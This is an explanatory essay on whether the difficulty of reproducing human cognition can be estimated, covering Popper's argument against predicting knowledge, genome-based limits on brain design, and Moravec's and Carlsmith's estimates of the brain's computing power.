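# Whether the difficulty of reproducing human cognition can be estimated without knowing how cognition works

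## What an estimate of the difficulty would have to measure

Human cognition includes perceiving, remembering, reasoning, using language, planning and learning new skills. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried since the 1950s to build machines that can do these things, but neither they nor neuroscientists can yet explain in detail how the brain does them. Many people have nevertheless estimated how long the program would have to be, and how much computing, how much trial and error and how many years the task would require. Their estimates can differ by many powers of ten.

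The numerical estimates depend on the disputed assumption that the difficulty of reproducing human cognition can be estimated before anyone understands how cognition works. One side holds that nobody can estimate the difficulty of building a machine whose principle is unknown. A builder can quote for a bridge because he knows what holds a bridge up, but any quote for a teleporter would be invented. The other side answers that human brains exist, and that the resources a brain uses are therefore an upper limit on what cognition requires, whether or not anyone understands the brain. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how a watch works can weigh one and learn that a timekeeper need not be any heavier.

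The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of difficulty. The builder's quote is a price for doing the job with methods he already has, while the weight of the watch shows what is possible but doesn't help a novice make one. An existence proof therefore puts an upper limit on what the best possible method requires, but not on what the best known method requires. Anyone who watched a bird in 1500 could see that a body heavier than air can fly on modest power. The observation was equally sound in 1900, but nobody could have used it in either year to predict when people would fly.

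### Four meanings of "difficulty"

Some of the confusion comes from the word itself, which can refer to at least four quantities.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object or behaviour. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity and have proved strict limits on how far anyone can determine it. Engineers measure the computing work needed to run a system in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication) and, as a rate, in FLOP per second. Estimates of this quantity usually use the brain as the reference, after converting its activity into a count of operations. Search effort is the work spent finding a design or training a system, including failed attempts. Calendar time is the number of years until somebody succeeds. It depends on the other quantities, but also on money, the price of hardware, how many people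 work on the problem and whether governments let them.

The length of a solution and the time it takes to carry out are not enough to determine how much work it takes to find. Suppose a safe has five dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, and a combination takes ten seconds to dial. There are ten billion possible combinations, so about 33 bits specify the right one. A thief who has to guess will try half the combinations on average, which takes nearly 1,600 years. A thousand thieves with identical safes, all set to the same combination, could divide the possibilities among them and finish in about a year and a half, but the total work would be the same. If each dial instead gives a faint click at the right number, a single thief can find the numbers one at a time, in about fifty tries each. He then needs about 250 tries, or some forty minutes, although the combination is just as long and takes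 just as long to dial.

A search can succeed in relatively few trials if it can recognise and keep partial successes, but it has almost no chance if success comes all at once or not at all. Natural selection and neural network training both keep partial successes, so an estimate of difficulty that treats either as a random draw from all possible designs will be far too high.

Description length puts one strict limit on search. A program of *n* bits is one of at most 2^*n* candidates, so a searcher able to test each candidate will find it within 2^*n* tries. This limit is useful for the safe. But at 300 bits, about forty characters of ordinary text, it already allows some 10^90 tries, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is too high to be useful for any interesting program. A short program can also take too long to run. One that plays perfect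 chess by following every line of play to its end takes a page or two to write, but no computer could finish computing its first move.

To convert the computing a search requires into a date, an estimator must assume how fast the available computing will grow. If the computing that a project can afford doubles every two years, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by about ten doublings, or twenty years. A very rough estimate of the computing required can therefore yield a usable estimate of the date, but only while the doubling continues.

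### Behaviour and mechanism

An estimate also has to specify whether the machine must reproduce human behaviour or the brain's mechanism. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to behaviour, meaning a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work by whatever internal means. A system that reproduces mechanism has to work internally as the brain does, as in emulation, where a copy of a particular brain runs on a computer.

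A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any schoolchild, and its designers did not need to know what happens in a child's head. The example is narrow and proves nothing about cognition as a whole, but it shows that matching a person's behaviour and emulating the person's brain can differ greatly in difficulty. A faithful emulation of a person would also behave like the person, so matching human behaviour requires at most as much computation as running the emulation. Evidence that neurons are very hard to simulate bears on the difficulty of emulation but leaves open whether an easier method could produce the same behaviour. Conversely, a machine that matched people at every task could leave brain emulation as far off as before.

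AGI and brain emulation are both less definite targets than their names suggest. Definitions of AGI differ over whether the machine must match an average person or the best expert, and over whether physical work counts. Emulation could mean copying only which cells connect to which, or copying the chemistry inside each cell, which is a larger task. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a million may be estimating the difficulty of different machines.

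### Ceilings and floors

An upper bound is a figure that the true difficulty does not exceed, and a lower bound is a figure that it does not fall below. The two need different kinds of evidence. If one driver gets from Leeds to Bristol in four hours, that shows the trip can be done in four hours, and nobody has to check the other roads. To show that it cannot be done in under three, someone would have to rule out every route and every vehicle, including helicopters.

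Mathematicians can sometimes prove a minimum difficulty for a task without knowing the best method. For example, sorting a shuffled pack of 52 cards by comparing two cards at a time takes at least 226 comparisons in the worst case. The pack can start in 52! arrangements, about 8 × 10^67. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* arrangements, and *k* must be at least the base-2 logarithm of 52!, which is about 225.6. The proof holds for every method that works by comparing pairs of cards, including methods that nobody has invented.

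However, a person can sort the deck without the 226 comparisons by laying each card straight into its place in a grid of four suits by thirteen ranks, which takes 52 placements and no comparisons between cards. The theorem is still true, but it covers only methods that sort by comparing cards. The first thing to check about a claimed lower bound on the computation that cognition requires is which class of methods it covers, because a correct proof about one class can be irrelevant to a machine that uses another.

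Informal lower bounds are usually weaker than this, because people infer them from the large amount of resources that known methods use. If those methods work, the resources they use are an upper bound on what the task requires. If they don't work, their failure is evidence about those methods, and perhaps weak evidence about similar ones.

Errors in upper bounds are harder to notice, and they arise when the bound leaves out some of what the example required. An adult brain runs on little power, but it developed through years of upbringing among other people, from a design that evolution had worked on for a very long time. An upper bound on the power needed to run a brain therefore doesn't limit the resources needed to develop one. Brains also consist of cells, while engineers work with chips, so the bound carries over only if chips can do what the cells do and there is a defensible way to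 convert between the resources each needs.

### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

Karl Popper (1972) makes a general argument against forecasts of this kind in the preface, written in July 1957, to *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was historicism, by which he meant the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history, and can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath it. He saw the stakes as political, and Herbert Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, a review of the book, observed that Popper connects political violence with the belief in inexorable laws of history.

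The argument has five steps. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. A theoretical science of history modeled on theoretical physics is therefore impossible, and the aim of historicism cannot be achieved.

The argument depends on the claim about knowledge, which Popper supports in two ways. His short argument is that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", in the English wording quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface. The post adds that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper considers his short argument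 sound but concedes that it is not a logical proof. For the proof he refers to longer works, which argue that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it completes the calculation only after the result has arrived. He extends this to societies of predictors that predict one another.

A machine with human cognition would presumably depend on knowledge that nobody yet has, so Popper's argument seems to rule out forecasting when it will arrive. The argument also applies to the part of the search effort that consists of human research. It does not apply to how short the program could be or how few operations it could run on, because those depend on what is possible rather than on historical events.

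One objection is that Popper's claim is true by definition. *Popper and the Course of History*, a Mises Wire article from an institute that promotes the Austrian School of economics, compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know an answer they do not know. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any question the students cannot answer. The objection is fair against the short version of Popper's argument, but it does limited damage because he makes his claim conditional on knowledge growing, and the article accepts that unforeseen knowledge will probably keep shaping history. The longer proof, about predictors, does not rest on the definition. More awkwardly, the argument itself needs a small forecast about history, that knowledge will keep growing and keep influencing events.

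A different reply matters more for estimates of difficulty. Mises Wire mentions in passing that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. In some cases, one can clearly also predict how much work something will take. A person about to multiply two four-digit numbers by hand knows beforehand that the answer will have seven or eight digits and that finding it will take sixteen single-digit multiplications and some adding. Popper's proof does not rule this out, because she has predicted the size of the result and the work needed to get it, but not the result itself.

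She can do it because she already has the method. A mathematician who sets out to prove an open conjecture has no such schedule and cannot promise that a proof exists. So the reply succeeds only where we can learn how much effort a discovery will take without knowing its content. We can learn this from a known procedure or a working example, and the existence of brains matters so much here because they are a working example. Without either, the forecaster has no basis for an estimate, as in the case of the builder and the teleporter.

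Nicholas Rescher (2012) draws much the same distinction in *The problem of future knowledge*. He thinks future knowledge is largely inscrutable to the present. He sees no inherent problem in predicting that someone will make a certain discovery, but he rules out forecasting its content in detail. He also gives a reason to distrust estimates of how much work remains. Geologists can estimate how much gold or oil is undiscovered because they know the extent of the earth, whereas nobody knows the extent of what science has yet to find. New science also brings new concepts, so Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics without learning the science from the ground up. A claim that AGI is three breakthroughs away assumes knowledge that nobody has of what remains to be discovered.

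Forecasters can make an estimate more secure by making it less detailed. Rescher gives the example of estimating a tree's height. An observer who puts it at about 25 feet may be wrong, but can be nearly certain that it is within ten feet of that figure, and completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, an estimate of the computing behind human cognition that spans many powers of ten may be secure, but whether it is useful depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

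Popper allows conditional predictions, which state that certain events will follow under certain conditions. Naimisha Forest cites Peter Turchin, who studies historical change with mathematical models and uses the word "prophecy" only for unconditional statements about the future. "If computing keeps getting cheaper at its past rate, a project of this size will be affordable in twenty years" is a conditional prediction, and people can check the trend along the way. That a project of this size will be enough to reproduce human cognition is a separate claim, which no price trend can support.

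Richard McDonough restates Popper's worry that an unforeseeable advance in knowledge may defeat any prediction of human development. Such an advance would affect different kinds of estimate differently. If someone finds an easier method, an upper bound on the difficulty remains true but becomes less interesting, while a lower bound that did not cover the new method is refuted. A predicted date can prove too late or too early, since a discovery may bring the machine closer or reveal an obstacle. Rescher cites a failed forecast that amounted to an infinite lower bound. The physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, judged it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap.

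## The genome as a limit on the length of the design

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated how long a program for human-like conversation would have to be, although nobody could then say how the brain produces conversation. His test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage then ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the lower end and thought that higher thinking used only a small part of the storage. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 digits.

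Turing thought the machines of 1950 were already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was to write the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate for fifty years, without a day off, would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 billion. This matches his guess of 10^9, but only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so his estimate assumes that the sixty people already knew how to write the program.

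Turing wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from the state of the mind at birth, education and other experience, so programmers could write a "child machine" and teach it the rest. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He hoped, without offering evidence, that there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He also saw that teaching could be slow. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. At one a second, 10^9 binary digits would take nearly 32 years of continuous teaching, so Turing wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a language.

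### How much the genome can hold

Turing's figure for the adult program was a guess, and he gave none for the child program. The genome gives a firmer figure, because every child grows from one and its length is known. DNA is a chain of base pairs with four possibilities at each position, so each position holds at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

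A list of the brain's connections would be far too long for the genome to hold. The brain has around 10^11 neurons, joined at about 10^14 synapses. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes a little over 36 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10^11), so a list that named the target of every synapse would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) does the same calculation and puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", although his own figures give slightly less than six. Ignoring the order of each neuron's connections would save eight or nine bits per synapse, but the list would still be about 450,000 times too long for the genome.

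The genome has room to specify every connection in a small nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of up to 2 × 10^8 bits. A table with one bit for every possible connection between those neurons takes only about 90,000 bits.

The human genome must therefore encode rules for growing and training a brain, and a short rule can specify the wiring of a very large brain. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Another rule, which Zador gives as an example, is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

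Identical twins share a genome but differ in their individual synapses, so the genome specifies a range of working brains and leaves much of the detail to chance and experience. Any brain in that range would be enough to reproduce human cognition, but emulating a particular person also requires the missing detail, so the genome sets no useful limit for that purpose. The genome also doesn't contain what an adult has learned, so the limit applies to the design of a newborn that can learn.

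The limit may also be very loose. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one, and nobody takes this as evidence that its brain's design is 40 times as long.

### The cost of the decoder

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the genome to argue that the brain's design is simpler than many people think. He started with the genome's 800 million bytes and estimated that lossless compression would reduce them to 50 million. He said about half of that concerned the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. Only the uncompressed figure is secure, because compression would have to remove fifteen-sixteenths of the genome to reach 50 million bytes, and the brain's share of the remainder is another guess.

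In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers rejected the premise that the brain's design is in the genome. He argued that the genome holds molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and that the brain arises from interactions among a few hundred billion cells, each responding to its neighbours and its own history. He wrote that the genome is the data and the development of the organism is the program. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he estimated at about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting. Biologists learned by experiment that RHEB helps control how cells multiply, which they could not have calculated from its sequence.

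The objection has an exact form in the theory of description length. The length of a program depends on the machine that reads it. To move a program from one machine to another, a programmer can always add a translator that makes the second machine behave like the first, and the length of the translator then counts towards the total. The genome is a program for a fertilised human egg. On an ordinary computer, the shortest program for a newborn's brain is at most as long as

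genome + decoder + required input from outside,

where the decoder is a description of the egg and of the chemistry by which it reads DNA. The 775 megabytes cover only the first term.

The length of the decoder is disputed. A forum comment, *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed*, replies to Myers that the genome itself encodes much of the cell's machinery, including its core metabolism, and that the known information outside the DNA sequence is tiny by comparison. Some decoder is still needed, because DNA in a test tube doesn't grow into anything. But the decoder seems to contain little design specific to human brains, since mouse eggs read their DNA with much the same machinery and grow into mice.

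A programmer could also try to write the decoder from basic physics. The equations are short and the description of one cell is finite, so the whole program might not be vastly longer than the genome. But no computer could simulate nine months of growth atom by atom. To make the program runnable, the programmer would have to replace most of the chemistry with shortcuts, and choosing them would require knowing what proteins such as RHEB do. Myers's objection therefore weakens the genome's bound on description length only to a limited extent, by adding a term of unknown size. It is a much stronger objection to the figure of a million lines, if that means lines that somebody could write today and run.

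Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome, and had meant only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that interactions during development keep adding information, so the size of the genome doesn't limit the complexity of the process. As a general claim, this is wrong. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi, and although the digits look patternless, those few lines fully describe them. Interactions add to the description length only when they bring in chance or something from outside. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, the neurobiologist Hiesinger says that growing a brain takes very little information compared with describing the end point bit by bit, but that nobody can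 predict the end point from the genome without growing the brain.

Myers's comparison with computers is better. You can't work out how much information it takes to make an operating system or a video game by counting the transistors in an Intel chip, and a perfect emulator of the chip comes with no software. Likewise, an adult brain contains a great deal that its genome does not. The comparison fits a newborn less well, because a newborn acquires what it later knows from its surroundings instead of having it installed.

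The neurologist Steven Novella, who mostly sides with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), argues that those surroundings shape the brain's design as well as its contents. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. Novella concludes that no brain exists before its interaction with the environment, and that Kurzweil's bound fails. He is right that a strict count of bits should include this input. But a builder doesn't have to write it. Ordinary scenes and speech are enough for a child, and they already exist, so the builder only has to connect the system to them.

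### Networks with small genomes

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck". He still thinks that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring, and that what looks like fast learning in animals depends on it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a pup raised by the other species digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even help, by favouring general wiring rules over special cases.

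Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, tested whether a small "genome" could specify an artificial neural network that works before any training of its own. Their genome was a small network that took the binary labels of two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them, roughly as molecular tags on cell surfaces guide real neurons to their partners. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits, then measured how well the rebuilt network performed without further training.

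| Task | Compression | Performance at the start | After ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | close to the fully trained level | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | close to the fully trained level | – |

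In the first row, 1,973 numbers replace 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, initial accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing, so the small network had encoded which connections go where as well as their overall distribution.

The head start did not make the photograph network learn faster afterwards. A genome evolved on digits gave no advantage on pictures of clothing, and the network learned them slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better, and the compressed version helped as much as copying every connection while using 92 times fewer numbers.

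These experiments make the genome argument more plausible, because they show that working networks can have very short descriptions. The highest ratio is still far below the brain's several hundred thousand. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which would allow much higher ratios in larger networks, but nobody has tested this on anything the size of a brain. The ratios also count only the numbers in the small networks, leaving out the labelling scheme and the code that builds the large network. Finding the small genomes took a lot of computation, because the method repeatedly trains the full network and feeds the result back into the genome. An animal's genome isn't updated with what the animal learns, and the researchers call their method biologically unrealistic.

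Other researchers have since worked on similar encodings. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. It reports that the generated networks matched directly trained ones on two tasks and had far more compressible connections. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment that is closer to biology. Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search to set only the probabilities of connection between cell types, and the resulting networks of spiking neurons had some innate control of movement.

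### A learning rule and what it learns

If the genome mostly stores inherited skills, a builder may have to reproduce a long and miscellaneous list of them, but the essential part of the design could be much shorter if the genome mostly specifies a way of learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for the second view in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026). He assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, to a "Learning Subsystem". It begins with billions or trillions of adjustable values set at random and produces useless output until experience tunes them. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem", which holds specific inherited instructions, such as which muscles to contract to vomit, and sends the rewards that direct learning.

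A learning rule can be far simpler than what it learns because its length doesn't depend on how much it learns. Byrnes points out that the same algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the rewards and data it receives. The genome doesn't have to describe the finished player of either game. On this view, most of the information in the wiring list that is missing from the genome comes from the world during a lifetime, much as Turing hoped it would for his child machine.

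In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes also argues that evolution can produce a mechanism that is almost impossible to explain even when its useful function is simple. A group of about thirty neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters generates a rhythm, and after decades of work researchers still can't fully explain how, but a programmer can generate a rhythm with one line of code. (Byrnes takes the example from a book and says that he hasn't checked its references.) He expects the cortex to be similar. If a circuit helps it to predict or plan better, there should be a reason people can understand, and somebody should be able to write ordinary code that does the same job. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may exist only because it helped slightly more often than it hurt.

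He thinks much of that untidy part can be left out. An AGI does not need instructions for vomiting, and people with very different social instincts still have general intelligence. He would keep something like curiosity and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to human speech. If he is right, the necessary design may be much shorter than the part of the genome that specifies the brain, because a long list of instincts can take up a lot of the genome while controlling a small volume of tissue.

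The argument is weakest on how little the learning part needs. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, describes its author's 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific training goals for different parts of the cortex. A builder might need many of these, and Zador's inherited wiring would add to the list. Byrnes calls his belief that people already roughly understand the cortex's algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and he acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries. He forecasts superintelligent machines of this kind in 5 to 25 years, but is unsure of both bounds.

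### Finding the short program

A program of 300 bits is already too long to find by blind search, and even Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes is 200 million bits. The length of the genome doesn't show how many programs of that size would work, or whether a searcher could recognise partial successes.

Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will improve it. That advantage requires some understanding of the machine. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) notes that nobody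 had yet reproduced evolution's inventiveness as a systematic way to discover powerful network designs. By Zador's account, the wiring rules evolved over hundreds of millions of years, through trials on quadrillions of animals.

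## The retina and counts of the brain's operations

The genome limits how long a brain's design can be, but not how much computing the finished brain does. Turing thought the machines of 1950 were already fast enough to imitate a person. In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, still believed that existing computers were adequate. He thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

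His student Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed after trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of images. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time, let alone do the work of a whole nervous system. He compared the brain's switching operations with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers, whose machines then performed about 10^6, thought his figure horribly pessimistic.

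### Scaling up from the retina

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started instead from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its job fairly well, and roboticists had written programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, laid out the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. An efficient robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion. Matching the retina therefore takes

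10^6 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec expressed the retinal figure as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) and multiplied it by the size of the brain relative to the retina. He used the same retinal figure in every version of his estimate but changed the multiplier.

| Work | What he scaled by | Brain relative to retina | Operations per second for the brain |
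|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* (1988) | number of neurons | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) | volume | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| *Rise of the Robots* | mass | 75,000 | about 10^14 |

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec restated the 1988 figures as one Cray 2 supercomputer for the retina and ten thousand for the brain. He later scaled by volume instead of neuron count because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000, which would give a total of 10^12. The choice of multiplier can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 100, and studying the retina more closely wouldn't show which multiplier is right.

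Even the size of the retina depends on which parts one counts. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec counted only the fifth of the retina's thickness that holds image-processing circuitry, which weighs about 0.02 grams. If he had also counted the light-sensing cells, his total for the brain would have been about five times smaller.

All these versions assume that the rest of the brain takes about as much computation to imitate, per neuron or per gram, as the retina does. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec concedes that most of the brain remains mysterious, but says that its neurons all seem to do about as much work as those of the visual system. The visual cortex gave him some support, since efficient programs for its tasks also needed over 100 calculations for each comparable judgement. He had no such comparison for the tissue that handles planning or language. The retina repeats one small job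 in a million places, which makes it convenient to program but perhaps unrepresentative. It may also do more than detect edges and motion, in which case the starting figure of 10^9 is too low.

The 1998 total works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so his figure applies to reproducing behaviour, not to emulating individual neurons.

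Moravec checked his estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a machine with about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third would have sounded plausible too.

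### How Moravec's forecasts turned out

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, and $10,000 computers to do so by 2020 or 2030. By his own later account, several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached it with 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars. In 1998 he raised the target to 10^14 and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. By 2020 a V100, a processor widely used for AI, cost about $10,000 and could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the speed he had forecast in 1988 for that price.

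The comparison favours Moravec, because it treats arithmetic on a specialised chip as equivalent to instructions executed by a general-purpose computer. Moravec himself rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 for anything else. But even dividing the chip's figure by ten would shift the date by only a few years at the growth rates he observed.

His forecasts of human-level AI did worse, at least those whose dates have passed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he described a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". *Mind Children* opens, as Kirkus Reviews quoted it, with the belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010, and machines with human intellect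 by 2040. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by 2010, but versatile household robots were not.

Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power long before anyone knew how to use such power to reproduce human cognition. Moravec partly foresaw this. In 1998 he predicted that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, because the owners of such machines would keep them for physics. He reasoned that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when millions of people could do the same work for much less.

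Hans Moravec used history to support the link between cheap hardware and AI. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. When the groups' computing power began to double every year, programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars improved quickly. This is decent evidence that too little computing power had held research back, but weaker evidence that enough of it would produce the missing programs on time.

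### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed such estimates for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted them partly to forecast when AGI might arrive. He consulted more than thirty experts and considered four ways to find a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software.

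The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model what neurons do. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive every second. Carlsmith allows 1 FLOP per spike at the low end, enough to add the spike's effect to the receiving neuron, and 100 at the high end to cover more complicated effects. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

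A model must also work out when each neuron fires, which costs more if the model is more detailed:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
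| Deep network that imitates one very detailed neuron model | 10^10 | about 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks many computational neuroscientists would consider even the Hodgkin–Huxley level of detail unnecessary, so he keeps 10^17 as the top of his range. He allows a similar amount for learning. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as diffusing chemicals, because most are slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may process some information, but they are only about as numerous as neurons, so including them would probably increase the total by less than a factor of two if each required as much computation as a neuron.

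Many earlier estimates also multiply synapses by firing rates. For example, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15. Such estimates range from 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Two estimates that agree provide little independent support for each other, because both would be wrong if a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count.

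The functional method generalises Moravec's approach. Estimators take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up the machine's computation to the whole brain. Estimates based on the retina, the hearing system, the cerebellum, or a comparison with deep learning systems for vision, speech and translation mostly fall between 10^12 and 10^15. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight than the mechanistic ones because it is unclear whether the machines fully do the job and whether the chosen part is typical of the brain. Some newer neural network models of retinal cells imply higher totals, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

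The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (A 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, gives 1.6 × 10^22 because it uses a lower energy per bit.)

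This method requires the least knowledge of how the brain works, since its inputs are the brain's power consumption and temperature. Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase per second, so to get a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith must assume that the brain erases at least about one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to match it. Physics does not guarantee this, because a machine can in principle compute without erasing anything. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the real requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit.

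The communication method starts from how fast signals travel around the brain's network. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that rate and converted it to FLOP/s using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and says he has not vetted its estimates.

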